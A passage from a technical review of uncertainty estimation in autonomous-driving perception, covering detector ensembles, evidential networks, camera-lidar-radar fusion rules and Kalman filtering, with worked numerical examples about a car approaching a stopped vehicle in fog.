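*GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on Cityscapes, a set of urban street photographs, and on a version with simulated fog that limits visibility to 150 metres. Its detector uses queries, which are learned vectors that the network turns into candidate objects. An established training method uses five separate groups of queries, and engineers normally discard four of them at run time. *GroupEnsemble* kept all five and blocked any exchange between them, so one pass gave five lists of boxes.

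| Method | D-ECE, clear | D-ECE, fog | Average precision, clear | Average precision, fog | Decoder time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single output | 11.8% | 17.1% | 37.8% | 26.1% | 10.7 ms |
| Dropout, 5 versions | 10.9% | 14.6% | 38.5% | 26.4% | 18.4 ms |
| Ensemble, 5 versions | 9.8% | 12.1% | 38.8% | 26.4% | 53.4 ms |
| Five query groups | 10.4% | 14.4% | 38.7% | 26.2% | 18.4 ms |
| Query groups with dropout | 10.4% | 14.0% | 39.2% | 26.6% | 18.4 ms |

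In fog, the ensemble was almost as well calibrated as the single network in clear air. But fog lowered the single network's average precision by 11.7 points, and the ensemble recovered only 0.3 of them. The ensemble also needed about twice as many parameters, even though its members shared the part of the network that processes the image. The times cover only the decoder, which turns image features into boxes, and were measured on a workstation graphics card. Yang and colleagues ran the dropout versions in parallel and the ensemble members one after another, which accounts for much of the difference in speed.

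On nuScenes, Beemelmanns and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with six versions of each kind. These are the figures for their camera detector:

| Method | D-ECE | LaECE | Miscalibration area, position | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network with variance output | 8.6% | 27.2% | 4.4% | 38.3% |
| Dropout | 9.5% | 30.1% | 35.9% | 36.9% |
| Ensemble | 9.1% | 32.8% | 28.9% | 33.2% |

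The miscalibration areas are very high, given that the worst possible value is 50%. This is probably partly because the researchers computed position uncertainty only from the spread of the boxes, which measures disagreement but not data uncertainty. If six versions all place the vehicle at 60 metres, the spread is zero, even if fog has made all six wrong by the same 5 metres.

The two studies also merged boxes differently. Beemelmanns and colleagues averaged the confidence scores of matching boxes. When Yang and colleagues tried averaging with their query groups, D-ECE was 14.1%, worse than the single output's 11.8%. They got 10.4% by multiplying the highest score by the share of groups that had found the object. Changing the merging rule alone therefore changed D-ECE by more than the gap between dropout and a full ensemble. The merging rule can't fully explain the difference between the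 studies, though, because Beemelmanns and colleagues also tried other merging strategies without success. They attribute this to the crowded scenes in nuScenes, where traffic cones and barriers stand so close together that the software merges boxes belonging to different objects. Boxes for a single stopped vehicle on a motorway should be much easier to merge. Yang and colleagues also measured D-ECE only at a confidence cut-off of 0.30, the practice that Kuzucu and colleagues showed can reverse a ranking.

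### Evidential networks

An evidential network tries to get both kinds of uncertainty from one pass. For each of K classes it outputs an amount of evidence e_k, which is zero or more. These amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities:

α_k = e_k + 1, S = Σ_k α_k, p_k = α_k / S, u = K / S

Here p_k is the probability of class k and u is the uncertainty, which falls from 1 towards 0 as evidence accumulates. With three classes (car, truck and bus), the possibilities include:

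| Evidence | Class probabilities | u |
|---|---|---|
| 27, 0, 0 | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 9, 9, 9 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |

The second row describes a familiar kind of image in which the classes really are hard to tell apart, and the third an image unlike anything in training. An ordinary classifier would give the same three probabilities for both. A common training loss is

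L = E[−ln π_y] + λ · KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

where π_y is the probability of the correct class, averaged over the Dirichlet distribution. The KL term measures how far that distribution is from a flat one, and λ is a weight that engineers choose. The first term rewards evidence for the right class, and the second discourages evidence in general.

The method appeals to people building real-time systems because it adds almost no run time. Hammam applies a Dirichlet layer to every pixel of a camera image and uses S to flag unknown objects. Box detectors are harder to train this way. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) cites a finding by Durasov and colleagues that the standard losses make detectors underconfident about real objects, because background examples vastly outnumber object examples.

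### Whether evidential networks measure model uncertainty

Model uncertainty should shrink as training data accumulate. Shen and colleagues proved that for a wide class of evidential losses it does not. If the network is flexible enough and training finds the best solution, the loss above leads to

α_k = 1 + η_k / λ

where η_k is the true probability of class k for the given input. Summing over the classes gives S = K + 1/λ. The number of training examples appears nowhere in this result, so for familiar inputs u depends only on the number of classes and on λ. With three classes, u is 3/13 = 0.23 for λ = 0.1 and 3/103 = 0.03 for λ = 0.01. A car programmed to slow down whenever u exceeds 0.2 would slow on every familiar frame with the first setting and on none with the second.

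Their experiments agreed with the proof. As they enlarged the training set, test accuracy rose, but the networks' model uncertainty stayed almost constant. Data uncertainty, which should be a fixed property of the input, changed with λ. Shen and colleagues attribute the problem to using a single set of weights, which leaves no other versions of the model to compare predictions with. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) is a similar critique.

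Evidential networks can still be good at flagging unfamiliar inputs. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the networks' close resemblance to an existing type of detector, which learns to give familiar data a high total score and flags inputs with a low total. If so, u is useful for flagging unfamiliar inputs, but its absolute value has no statistical meaning.

Some defenders accept this. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), a study of web-search behaviour, agrees with Meinert and colleagues that practitioners should treat evidential learning as a useful heuristic. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) concedes that u does not vanish with more data and reinterprets it as "distributional" uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the class probabilities for a given input once the weights are fixed. It supports this by showing that u rises and falls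 with standard measures of distributional uncertainty. This is weak evidence because those measures come from the same Dirichlet distribution and, by the paper's own derivation, also shrink roughly as 1/S.

Yoon and Kim (2025) tried to repair the method in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* by replacing the Dirichlet distribution with a more general one that can have several peaks. Its average model uncertainty fell steadily as the training set grew from 500 to 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, while that of the ordinary version followed no consistent trend. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) reports a similar decline for another method. However, a score equal to one divided by the number of training images would also pass this test, even though it could not tell one frame from another. Yoon and Kim acknowledge that their method works only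 for classification so far and does not fully separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

Carlotti and colleagues independently confirmed that λ determines u. Their repair multiplies the class probabilities by the number of training examples and by a density estimate, which measures how common similar inputs were in training. Evidence therefore grows with data and stays low for unfamiliar inputs. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the method reached an AUROC of 0.966, compared with 0.963 for an ensemble that needs several passes. Removing the density estimate lowered AUROC to 0.50, which is chance level, while removing the classifier and keeping the density estimate left AUROC unchanged. The method's ability to recognise unfamiliar images therefore came entirely from the density estimate, which does not require an evidential network.

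Shen and colleagues' own remedy again uses an ensemble. They train several networks on random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This moves the extra computation from run time to training. The method was among the best in their tests, but like nearly all the experiments in this dispute, those tests used small photographs rather than driving data.

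### Distance from familiar features

Before a network outputs a box, it represents the candidate object as a list of numbers, its features. If the features of a new object lie far from those of the training objects, the network is working outside its experience. Beemelmanns and colleagues ran their trained detector over the training set again and saved the 256 features of every correctly detected object. For each class they then fitted a probability density q_c to these features. At run time they compute the density for each new candidate z, weighting each class by its share ω_c of the training objects:

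q(z) = Σ_c ω_c q_c(z)

A low density q(z) means that the candidate resembles few of the objects the detector handled correctly in training. The densities fell steadily as the researchers brightened the camera images. A flexible density model took 9 milliseconds for 300 candidates, while a simple mixture of normal distributions took 0.6 milliseconds and was almost as useful. The researchers mainly use the density to recalibrate the detector's confidence.

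Feature density measures how unfamiliar an input is. This is close to model uncertainty but has no natural unit, so a low density cannot be converted into metres of position error. An unusual vehicle can have unfamiliar features even when the detector has located it perfectly. It is more dangerous when an unknown object ends up with the features of a familiar one, which can happen because a network learns to discard information that did not help it in training. Shen and colleagues also found that density models may perform poorly even with a moderate number of features.

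Williams (2024), in *Learning Distributional Uncertainty Estimation for Semantic Segmentation*, tries to shape the network's features during training instead of using whatever features it happens to learn. One of the methods uses unlabelled driving images from unfamiliar conditions to teach the network to separate them from familiar ones. Avoiding labels saves a lot of work, because people needed about 1.5 hours to label and check each Cityscapes image, or 7,500 hours for all 5,000.

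### When the object has no box

None of the box-based estimates covers an object that the detector misses entirely. The variance loss compares a predicted position with a true one, so the network learns variance only from boxes that match a real object. Density can be computed only for a candidate box, and an ensemble gives an estimate only if at least one member detects something. If the camera network classifies the stopped vehicle as road, the planner receives an empty list with no σ, no u and no density. Such misses are common even in one of the strongest detectors that Kuzucu and colleagues tested.

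Ensembles contain some evidence of missed objects, but the usual merging rules discard it. Beemelmanns and colleagues deleted any box that only one of the six versions had produced. If only one group in five finds a box, the rule used by Yang and colleagues lowers its confidence from 1 to 0.2, below their cut-off of 0.30. These rules make sense for removing false detections. But when a car is approaching fog, a vehicle detected by one network in five is a good reason to slow down, so a monitor should keep such boxes even if the object list leaves them out.

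A more thorough remedy is to estimate uncertainty for every location instead of every object. Segmentation networks such as Hammam's do this for each pixel, and occupancy networks such as the one in *OCCUQ* (2025) do it for each cell of a three-dimensional grid around the car. Where fog stops lidar pulses from returning, the grid can mark the road as unknown, whereas an object list would be empty.

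Deciding whether a region is clear takes more than a calibrated probability for each cell, because the answer also depends on how the cells are correlated. Suppose the lane ahead consists of 50 cells, each with a perfectly calibrated 1% chance of being occupied. If the cells are independent, the chance that the whole lane is clear is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If they can only be occupied all together, by one large vehicle, it is 99%. This dependence may explain why the correction in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* worked for regions of one size and barely helped at other sizes. A dense map can also assign high confidence to wrong labels, for instance by labelling grey pixels as road.

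A separate failure predictor, like the one that triggered evasive manoeuvres on the drone flown by Daftry and colleagues, scores the whole image rather than individual boxes. The score doesn't indicate where the problem is, so a car could use it to slow down but not to steer around anything.

A false-negative alarm is more specific because it flags places where the detector has probably missed an object. To build one, engineers run the detector on labelled frames that it did not train on, collect the objects it missed, and use them to train a second network to find such places. Because misses are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose the detector misses an object in 100 out of 10,000 frames, and the alarm catches 80 of these but also goes off on 2% of the other frames. That makes 198 false alarms in less than 17 minutes of driving at ten frames a second, and only 29% of all alarms are real.

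An alarm that relies on the same camera cannot find an object that has left no trace in the image. In dense fog, a distant vehicle may lose so much contrast that a second network cannot detect it either. A camera-based estimate can then provide at most the distance beyond which the camera cannot detect a vehicle. Any further information has to come from another sensor.

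## Combining the uncertainties of several sensors

A second sensor can reduce the uncertainty about where an object is, and if the sensors' errors are independent, a simple formula gives the reduction. Suppose two sensors measure the distance to the stopped vehicle as x₁ and x₂, with error variances σ₁² and σ₂². If neither sensor is biased, the weighted average w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂ is not biased either, and its variance is

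w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²). Each sensor's weight is therefore proportional to the inverse of its variance. Putting this weight back into the expression gives the fused variance:

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

If a lidar places the vehicle at 62 metres with σ = 1 metre and a camera places it at 66 metres with σ = 4 metres, the lidar's estimate gets 16 times the weight of the camera's. The fused distance is 62.2 metres, with σ = 0.97 metres. Under this formula, the fused σ is always smaller than either sensor's own.

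Some learned detectors apply the same rule to features inside the network instead of to distances. *Mutual Information-calibrated Conformal Feature Fusion for Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal 3D Object Detection* (Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues, 2023) fuses camera and lidar features with the matrix version of the rule. *MambaFusion* (2026) uses inverse-variance weights to reduce the influence of unreliable regions.

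### When sensors disagree

Suppose one sensor places the vehicle at 30 metres and the other at 50 metres, each with σ = 1 metre. The formula gives 40 metres with σ = 0.7 metres, so the 90% interval runs from about 39 to 41 metres, where neither sensor detected anything. The fused variance does not depend on x₁ or x₂, so it would be the same if both sensors had reported 40 metres. Under the braking assumptions used earlier, a car travelling at 73 km/h can stop within 40 metres. If the vehicle is actually at 30 metres, the car hits it at about 42 km/h.

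At least one sensor has made an error far larger than its σ allows for. Perhaps the lidar echo came from a fog bank, or the sensors detected two different vehicles. Before fusing the estimates, software can catch this with the test for two estimators described earlier, whose ratio is 400/2 = 200 here instead of about 1. It can then keep both positions and brake for the nearer one. If it must report a single estimate, it can treat the two positions as equally likely, which gives a mean of 40 metres and a σ of 10 metres, at least wide enough to show the planner that the position is uncertain.

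Stutts and colleagues adjust their intervals using what they call the mutual information between the sensors:

½ log₂( |V_camera| · |V_lidar| / |V_joint| )

Each V is a covariance matrix, and |V| is its determinant. Substituting the paper's formula for V_joint reduces the expression to ½ log₂ |V_camera + V_lidar|. This depends on each sensor's uncertainty but not on whether the sensors' readings agree, so it can't be used to check for conflict.

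### Failures with a common cause

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of pedestrians. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian in 1 case out of 10,000. But suppose there is fog 5% of the time, and each sensor misses 15% of pedestrians in fog. For the overall rate to stay at 1%, each must miss only 0.26% in clear air. The joint rate is then

0.05 × 0.15² + 0.95 × 0.0026² = 0.0011

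or about 1 in 900. That is eleven times the rate under independence, and more than 99% of the joint misses happen in fog, where the rate is 1 in 44.

Even this calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently within the fog. If all the foggy misses happen in dense patches that make up a fifth of the foggy time, each sensor misses 75% of pedestrians there, and the joint rate rises to about 1 in 180. Each sensor's overall miss rate is 1% whichever assumption holds, so engineers have to count how often both sensors miss the same pedestrian, because they can't work out the joint rate by testing each sensor separately.

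Position errors can share a cause too. If two sensors each have σ = 1 metre and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is (1 + ρ)/2, whereas the formula for independent errors gives 1/2. With ρ = 0.5, the true σ of the average is 0.87 metres, but the formula gives 0.71. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, warns that the correlation is often unknown when software fuses the outputs of separate tracking filters or reuses a map. The same problem arises when combining successive frames from one sensor.

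### Fusing when the correlation is unknown

Covariance intersection is the standard cautious alternative. It fuses two estimates with covariances P₁ and P₂ as follows:

P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹

x = P(ωP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹x₂)

The designer picks ω between 0 and 1, usually to make P as small as possible. *State Estimation* (2026) notes that the fused covariance is safe for any ω in this range, whatever the correlation. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) points out that if both sensors report a variance of 1, the fused variance is also 1, because one cannot claim a gain in precision without knowing the correlation.

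For a single distance, minimising P means using only the better sensor. The method is more useful when the sensors have different strengths. Suppose a camera has a σ of 2 metres along the road and 0.5 metres across it, and a radar has the reverse. Covariance intersection with ω = ½ gives a σ of 0.69 metres in both directions. Assuming independent errors would give 0.49 metres, which may be too optimistic.

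*Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) states that the guarantee holds only if each input covariance is itself large enough. The readings at 30 and 50 metres violate this condition. Even if their errors were perfectly negatively correlated, their difference would have a σ of only 2 metres, so a 20-metre gap is practically impossible unless at least one stated variance is wrong. Covariance intersection with ω = ½ would still return 40 metres, with σ = 1 metre.

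Assuming nothing about the correlation also ignores what engineers may know, for instance that fog affects two sensors in similar ways but that their electronic noise is independent. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) describes fusion with wholly unknown correlation as a mature subject and fusion with partial knowledge of the correlation, including "common noise", as an active research area. If each sensor misses 1% of pedestrians, the equally cautious assumption is that both miss the same 1%, in which case the second sensor adds no protection.

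### Combining class probabilities

Class probabilities need other rules. Tian, Cheung and colleagues (2019), in *UNO*, an early attempt to handle sensor damage absent from the training data, used a rule called noisy-or. For each class c, it combines the probabilities p_i(c) from the separate sensor networks:

I(c) = 1 − Π_i (1 − p_i(c))

It then divides each I(c) by the sum over all classes. A class scores highly if at least one network is confident of it.

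Before combining the networks' predictions, the method flattens the probabilities of any network whose input looks unusual. It multiplies the network's raw class scores by a ratio that is 1 on normal images and falls as average uncertainty rises above its training level. With a ratio of one third, a two-class prediction of 95% becomes 73%. Tian and colleagues trained on simulated scenes in clear air and moderate fog, then tested on denser fog, snow, frost and image noise. They reported a 28% relative improvement in mean IoU over the best existing fusion methods.

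The rule assumes that each network can identify a class independently of the others. Tian and colleagues argue that this holds because each network computes its output separately. But the networks' errors can be correlated, because the same fog can degrade both inputs.

Noisy-or also distorts confidence. Suppose one network gives 90% to "vehicle" out of ten classes, and the other gives 10% to every class. The second network adds no information, so the combined probability of "vehicle" should stay at 90%. Noisy-or preserves the ranking of the classes but lowers this probability to 48%, so the output is no longer calibrated.

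Noisy-or, like averaging in an ensemble, makes conflict look like ignorance. Dempster–Shafer theory separates the two by letting a sensor leave part of its belief uncommitted. Suppose the camera assigns 0.8 to "vehicle" and leaves 0.2 uncommitted, while the lidar assigns 0.7 to "road" and leaves 0.3. The conflict is the product of the incompatible beliefs, 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and it would be zero if neither sensor had any evidence. Dempster's rule discards this amount and rescales the rest, which gives 0.55 to "vehicle" and 0.32 to "road". A monitor should keep the 0.56, because the rescaled beliefs no longer show it.

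Uncommitted belief matters a good deal in fog. A lidar that gets almost no light back from beyond 36 metres has no evidence about whether there is a vehicle at 62 metres. If the software counts the missing echo as evidence of an empty road, it will register a conflict with a radar that detects the vehicle or, worse, cancel the radar's detection.

Evidential networks supply suitable inputs, since e_k/S can serve as the belief in class k and u as the uncommitted part. However, Shen and colleagues proved that the size of u depends on the training setting λ. If two three-class networks each assign all their evidence to a different class, the conflict is 0.59 with λ = 0.1 and 0.94 with λ = 0.01, so an alarm threshold chosen for one setting would be wrong for the other. Dempster's rule also assumes independent sources, so it does not account for common causes of error.

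### How Cocoon weights camera and lidar features

Most recent detectors fuse features inside the network, before there are any boxes or probabilities to combine. *Leveraging Uncertainties for Deep Multi-modal Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version that used uncertainty. A lidar network proposed boxes with variances, and a fusion network was trained on boxes sampled from those distributions so that it learned to handle poor proposals. Average precision rose by up to 7%, and by up to 20% when the camera and lidar data were misaligned in time. But the fusion network could not detect an object that the lidar network had failed to propose, so adding the camera would not have helped with a vehicle hidden from the lidar by fog.

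*Cocoon* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2024) sets the camera and lidar weights separately for each candidate object. It converts the object's camera and lidar features into a common format of 128 numbers. It also learns one reference point per class, which minimizes the summed distance to that class's features. For a clearly visible car, the features from both sensors lay within 0.1 of the car reference point, and the next nearest class was about 9 or more away. For an occluded construction vehicle, the features lay several units from every reference point in some layers of the network, and the nearest point was usually for the wrong class.

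The system puts the two sensors on the same scale by comparing their current distances with those from held-out examples, a technique borrowed from conformal prediction. For each sensor, it computes P, the share of held-out distances at least as large as the current one. If P is 0.1 for the camera and 0.6 for the lidar, the camera gets 0.1/0.7 = 14% of the weight and the lidar 86%. A second factor adjusts these weights according to how stable the nearest reference point is across the network's layers.

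Dividing each sensor's P by the total discards the information most important to a safety monitor. Two sensors with equal P each get half the weight, whether P is 0.6 or 0.01. A monitor would need the original P values to detect that neither sensor can be trusted.

### Three other ways to set the weights

In *Hyperdimensional Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Uncertainty Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles Perception*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare features with typical driving conditions. They project each sensor's features into vectors with thousands of dimensions, where unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular. They then add up all the training vectors from one condition, such as night or rain, to get a prototype that remains similar to each of them. At run time, a small trained layer turns the similarities between the new features and the prototypes into weights. The method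 needs only one pass, but it requires training data labelled by condition.

*CRUISE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the features at each location are from the nearest stored training example. A large distance can mean a damaged sensor or just an unusual scene. To tell these apart, *CRUISE* passes the distances to a vision-language model originally developed to find defects in industrial products. The model outputs a map of unreliable regions, which the fusion stage suppresses.

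Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, create the damage themselves. They add eight kinds of camera fault and five kinds of lidar fault to training data, including mud on the lens and a blocked sector of the lidar's view. Because they know where the damage is, they can give each location a severity M between 0 and 1 and train the network to output the variance

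V_damaged = V_clean · e^(αM)

For most outputs α is 3, so complete destruction should raise the variance about twentyfold. The fusion stage then gives less weight to high-variance locations and adjusts how much it relies on each of the two sensors.

All four studies report gains on metrics that run from 0 to 100. AP is average precision, and IoU here applies to image regions instead of boxes. Driving score combines distance completed with penalties for infractions. The studies use different base models and test data, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods.

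| Study | Test | Measure | Ordinary fusion | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | nuScenes, undamaged | AP | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| Cho and colleagues, faster version | nuScenes, all cameras black | AP | 45.1 | 51.3 |
| Chen and colleagues | aiMotive, blur, bad exposure or lidar fog | AP | 63.8 | 65.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | DeLiVER, bad weather and sensor damage | IoU | 66.3 | 67.6 |
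| Wang and colleagues | aiMotive, undamaged | AP | 65.9 | 68.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | DeLiVER, varied weather | IoU | 49.3 | 52.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | MFNet, camera and thermal images | IoU | 58.5 | 59.8 |
| Tao and colleagues | Longest6 simulated routes, damaged camera | Driving score | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| Tao and colleagues | Longest6, damaged lidar | Driving score | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Tao and colleagues | Longest6, both damaged | Driving score | 24.5 | 38.2 |

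Cocoon helped far more with the cameras blacked out than with undamaged sensors, and the driving score rose most with both sensors damaged. The gains also depend on the base model. When Cho and colleagues added Cocoon to another detector, TransFusion, and blacked out the cameras, AP rose only from 67.2 to 67.3, in a test with just 120 samples.

CRUISE's advantage over its closest rival is smaller than its published comparison suggests. On damaged aiMotive data, CRUISE scored 65.9, against 64.0 for the best of four other uncertainty methods. The comparison omits Chen and colleagues' own method, which had scored 65.2. The scores for the four methods are identical to the ones Chen and colleagues had published, even though one paper describes the lidar damage as noise and the other as fog. The CRUISE results are also inconsistent. For the complete system on undamaged aiMotive data, the main comparison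 gives 68.4 and a test of the system's components gives 73.4, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence that one method is better.

Weighting by uncertainty can also hide objects. For objects more than 75 metres away in rain, the ordinary model in Chen and colleagues' tests scored 42.7, their own method 40.5 and the other four uncertainty methods between 26 and 31. They suggest that distance and rain together probably made the features so uncertain that the weighting nearly erased them, while the ordinary model could still make a rough prediction. A car that needs 82 metres to stop has to detect objects at this range. It should slow down when there is faint evidence of a vehicle, but the weighting can remove that evidence during fusion.

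Some of these systems are also slow. Cocoon raised processing time on its main detector from 1.1 to 1.6 seconds per frame, and a vehicle at 110 km/h travels 15 metres in the extra half second. CRUISE took up to 0.70 seconds. Tao and colleagues' system took only 0.034 seconds, in which the same vehicle travels about one metre.

### Better accuracy does not show better calibration

None of the gains in the table shows that the final confidence is reliable. Average precision depends only on how a detector ranks its boxes. Replacing every confidence score with its square root would leave average precision unchanged, although a box with a score of 0.25 would now have 0.50. Mean IoU depends only on which class gets the highest probability at each pixel, and driving score doesn't involve the stated confidence. The experiments do show that the weights improve fusion.

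Of the four studies, only the one by Chen and colleagues measured the calibration of the fused output. On DeLiVER, where the network must classify every pixel, their method reduced the expected calibration error from 1.53% to 1.20% on average and from 1.67% to 1.35% in fog. The other four uncertainty methods in the comparison also improved calibration, to between 1.34% and 1.41%, and all five involved retraining the layers after fusion, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training rather than the uncertainty estimates. The error is also calculated over all pixels together, so a distant vehicle, which covers well under 1% of an image, hardly affects it.

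Cho and colleagues checked coverage, and their 90% intervals contained the true value close to 90% of the time. But the ten datasets they used covered subjects such as medical spending and blog comments, and none involved driving. Wang and colleagues report only accuracy. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their camera and lidar variances remain miscalibrated relative to each other. Their training target also ties variance to the severity of the damage using a factor they chose, so a twentyfold increase in variance doesn't mean the squared error is twenty times as large. Beemelmanns and colleagues measured box calibration in detail, but separately for a camera detector and a lidar detector.

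### Removing a sensor

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating Multimodal Learning*, proposed checking that a fused model's confidence does not rise when one sensor is removed. Their measure, the violating ranking rate, is the share of comparisons in which it does rise. They tested three classification methods, two of them designed to work with missing inputs, and in all three, confidence rose for a large share of samples.

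Different samples relied too heavily on different inputs, so lowering the overall weight of one sensor would have fixed some cases and worsened others. Ma and colleagues instead add a penalty during training:

max(0, confidence without the sensor − confidence with it)

The penalty is zero when removing a sensor doesn't raise the model's confidence. If a model is 70% confident with both sensors and 85% confident with the camera alone, the penalty is 0.15.

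However, the principle is too strict to apply to every frame. Suppose a camera and a lidar each distinguish "vehicle" from "road" correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors and both answers equally likely beforehand. When they agree, a perfectly calibrated model is 98.8% confident. When they disagree, it is only 50% confident, and removing the lidar would raise its confidence to 90%. The model would therefore violate the principle on the 18% of frames where the sensors disagree. More information can't lower a calibrated model's confidence on average, but it can on a particular frame. The penalty therefore discourages a model from becoming less confident when a second sensor contradicts the first, which is when a car should become more cautious.

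Removing a sensor is a more informative test when that sensor carries only noise. Confidence should then stay the same, and any change shows that the noise was influencing the answer. Engineers can also remove a sensor to check for redundancy. If a car has a camera and a lidar, and blanking out the lidar never changes the output, the fused confidence depends on the camera alone.

### When one sensor dominates

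Inverse-variance weighting gives the most influence to the sensor that reports the smallest variance, whether or not that variance is accurate. Suppose a lidar correctly places a vehicle at 50 metres with σ = 1 metre, and a faulty sensor places it at 30 metres with σ = 0.1 metres. The faulty sensor gets 100 times the weight, and the fused estimate is 30.2 metres with σ = 0.1 metres. Variance errors of this size do occur. The lidar programs that Rønning and colleagues tested understated their variances by a factor of at least a hundred.

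Fixed equal weights don't solve the problem. In Tao and colleagues' simulated drives with a damaged camera and a healthy lidar, equal weighting scored 14.7, while using only the damaged camera scored 18.4. Scores varied by about 6 points between runs, so the difference may be due to chance, but adding the healthy lidar evidently didn't help.

Learned weights can also be wrong. When Tao and colleagues damaged both sensors, their system cut the lidar's influence sharply but gave the damaged camera more weight as the damage increased. Shifting the camera's colours raised the variance by a factor of only 1.1. In CRUISE, the formula for a sensor's overall weight includes a term that grows as the sensors' uncertainty scores diverge. This term adds the same amount to every sensor, so it pulls the weights towards equality. With the published settings, if one of two sensors has the worst possible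 score and the other has the best, the worse one still gets 30% of the weight, although the map of unreliable regions may already have suppressed many of its features.

A deliberate attack could be harder to catch than a fault, but the four studies tested only faults and bad weather. Methods based on distance from familiar features give high weight to inputs that resemble the training data, so a convincing fake vehicle could receive more weight than a real one seen through fog. Limiting the weight of any single sensor reduces the harm it can do, but also limits how far the system can rely on the last working sensor. Tao and colleagues keep each sensor's share of the weight between 15% and 85%.

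Comparing sensors before fusion offers some protection against attacks, because an attacker would have to fool several sensors consistently. With two sensors, a conflict shows that something is wrong but not which sensor to believe. A third sensor allows a majority vote, but the vote can give the wrong answer if two sensors fail together. In dense fog, a camera and a lidar may both report an empty road and outvote the radar, even though only the radar has detected a stopped vehicle.

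## Combining readings over time

The car approaching the stopped vehicle can combine readings from several frames. Its sensors deliver about ten frames a second, so a vehicle that fog hides in one frame may appear in the next, and random errors in the distance readings partly cancel over several frames. As with combining sensors, the benefit depends on how independent the errors are. Assuming independence is harder to justify for successive frames, because the same sensor records them through much the same fog.

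### Predict, then update

The standard method is the Bayes filter. It keeps a probability distribution over the true state x, called the belief, and revises it in two steps:

predicted(x_t) = ∫ p(x_t | x_(t−1)) · belief(x_(t−1)) dx_(t−1)

belief(x_t) = η · p(z_t | x_t) · predicted(x_t)

The first step projects the old belief forward in time using a model of how things move. The second step multiplies the result by the probability of the new reading z_t given each possible state, and η rescales the product into a probability distribution.

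The Kalman filter is the special case in which motion is linear and errors are normally distributed, so a mean and a variance describe the whole belief. Here, m is the estimated distance to the stopped vehicle, P is the variance of that estimate, and d is the distance the car travels per frame. Q is the variance that uncertain motion adds in each frame, and R is the variance of a reading's error.

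Predict: m⁻ = m − d, P⁻ = P + Q

Update: K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R), m = m⁻ + K(z − m⁻), P = (1 − K)P⁻

The gain K determines how far the estimate moves towards the new reading. Suppose d is 3 metres, Q is 0.2 m² and R is 1 m². In the first frame, the lidar reads 60 metres. In the second, fog blocks the lidar, so the filter predicts but does not update.

| Moment | Distance | Variance | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
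| Start | 62 m | 0.8 m² | 0.89 m |
| Frame 1, predicted | 59 m | 1.0 m² | 1.00 m |
| Frame 1, after the reading | 59.5 m | 0.5 m² | 0.71 m |
| Frame 2, predicted, no reading | 56.5 m | 0.7 m² | 0.84 m |

If the lidar stays blocked for ten frames, σ grows to 1.58 metres.

The filter can easily combine sensors with different rates. It predicts forward to the time of the next reading, whichever sensor it comes from, and updates with that sensor's R. This requires accurate time stamps. At 110 km/h, a reading that is 50 milliseconds older than its time stamp puts the vehicle 1.5 metres too far away.

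As with fusing two sensors, the filter's stated variance is calculated without using the readings, so its accuracy depends on the assumed process noise Q and measurement noise R. If R was measured in clear air, the filter will be overconfident in fog.

P also describes only where the vehicle is, not whether it exists. Trackers usually handle existence separately, by deleting a track after too many missed detections. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a scenario with a stopped car ahead, in which the tracker drops the car after nine consecutive misses and five more misses lead to a crash. At ten frames a second and 110 km/h, an approaching car would travel 28 metres during the first nine misses, while its tracker relied on prediction alone.

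### Old errors counted as new evidence

The update step assumes that each reading brings a fresh error, unrelated to the errors before it. Suppose instead that n readings each have an error of standard deviation σ, and that any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their sum contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, so the variance of their average is

[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

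With σ = 1 metre and ρ = 0.5, the average behaves as follows:

| Readings | σ if errors were independent | Actual σ | How often the stated 90% interval is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 m | 1.00 m | 90% |
| 10 | 0.32 m | 0.74 m | 52% |
| 100 | 0.10 m | 0.71 m | 18% |

Adding frames never brings the actual σ below √0.5, or 0.71 metres, because averaging cancels only part of the error. Each error behaves like the sum of a part that all the readings share and a part that is new each time, and only the new part averages out. The shared part could come from a misaligned camera, or from a network that always places half-hidden vehicles too near. The last 90 readings in the table barely improve the estimate, but they make its stated uncertainty much less accurate.

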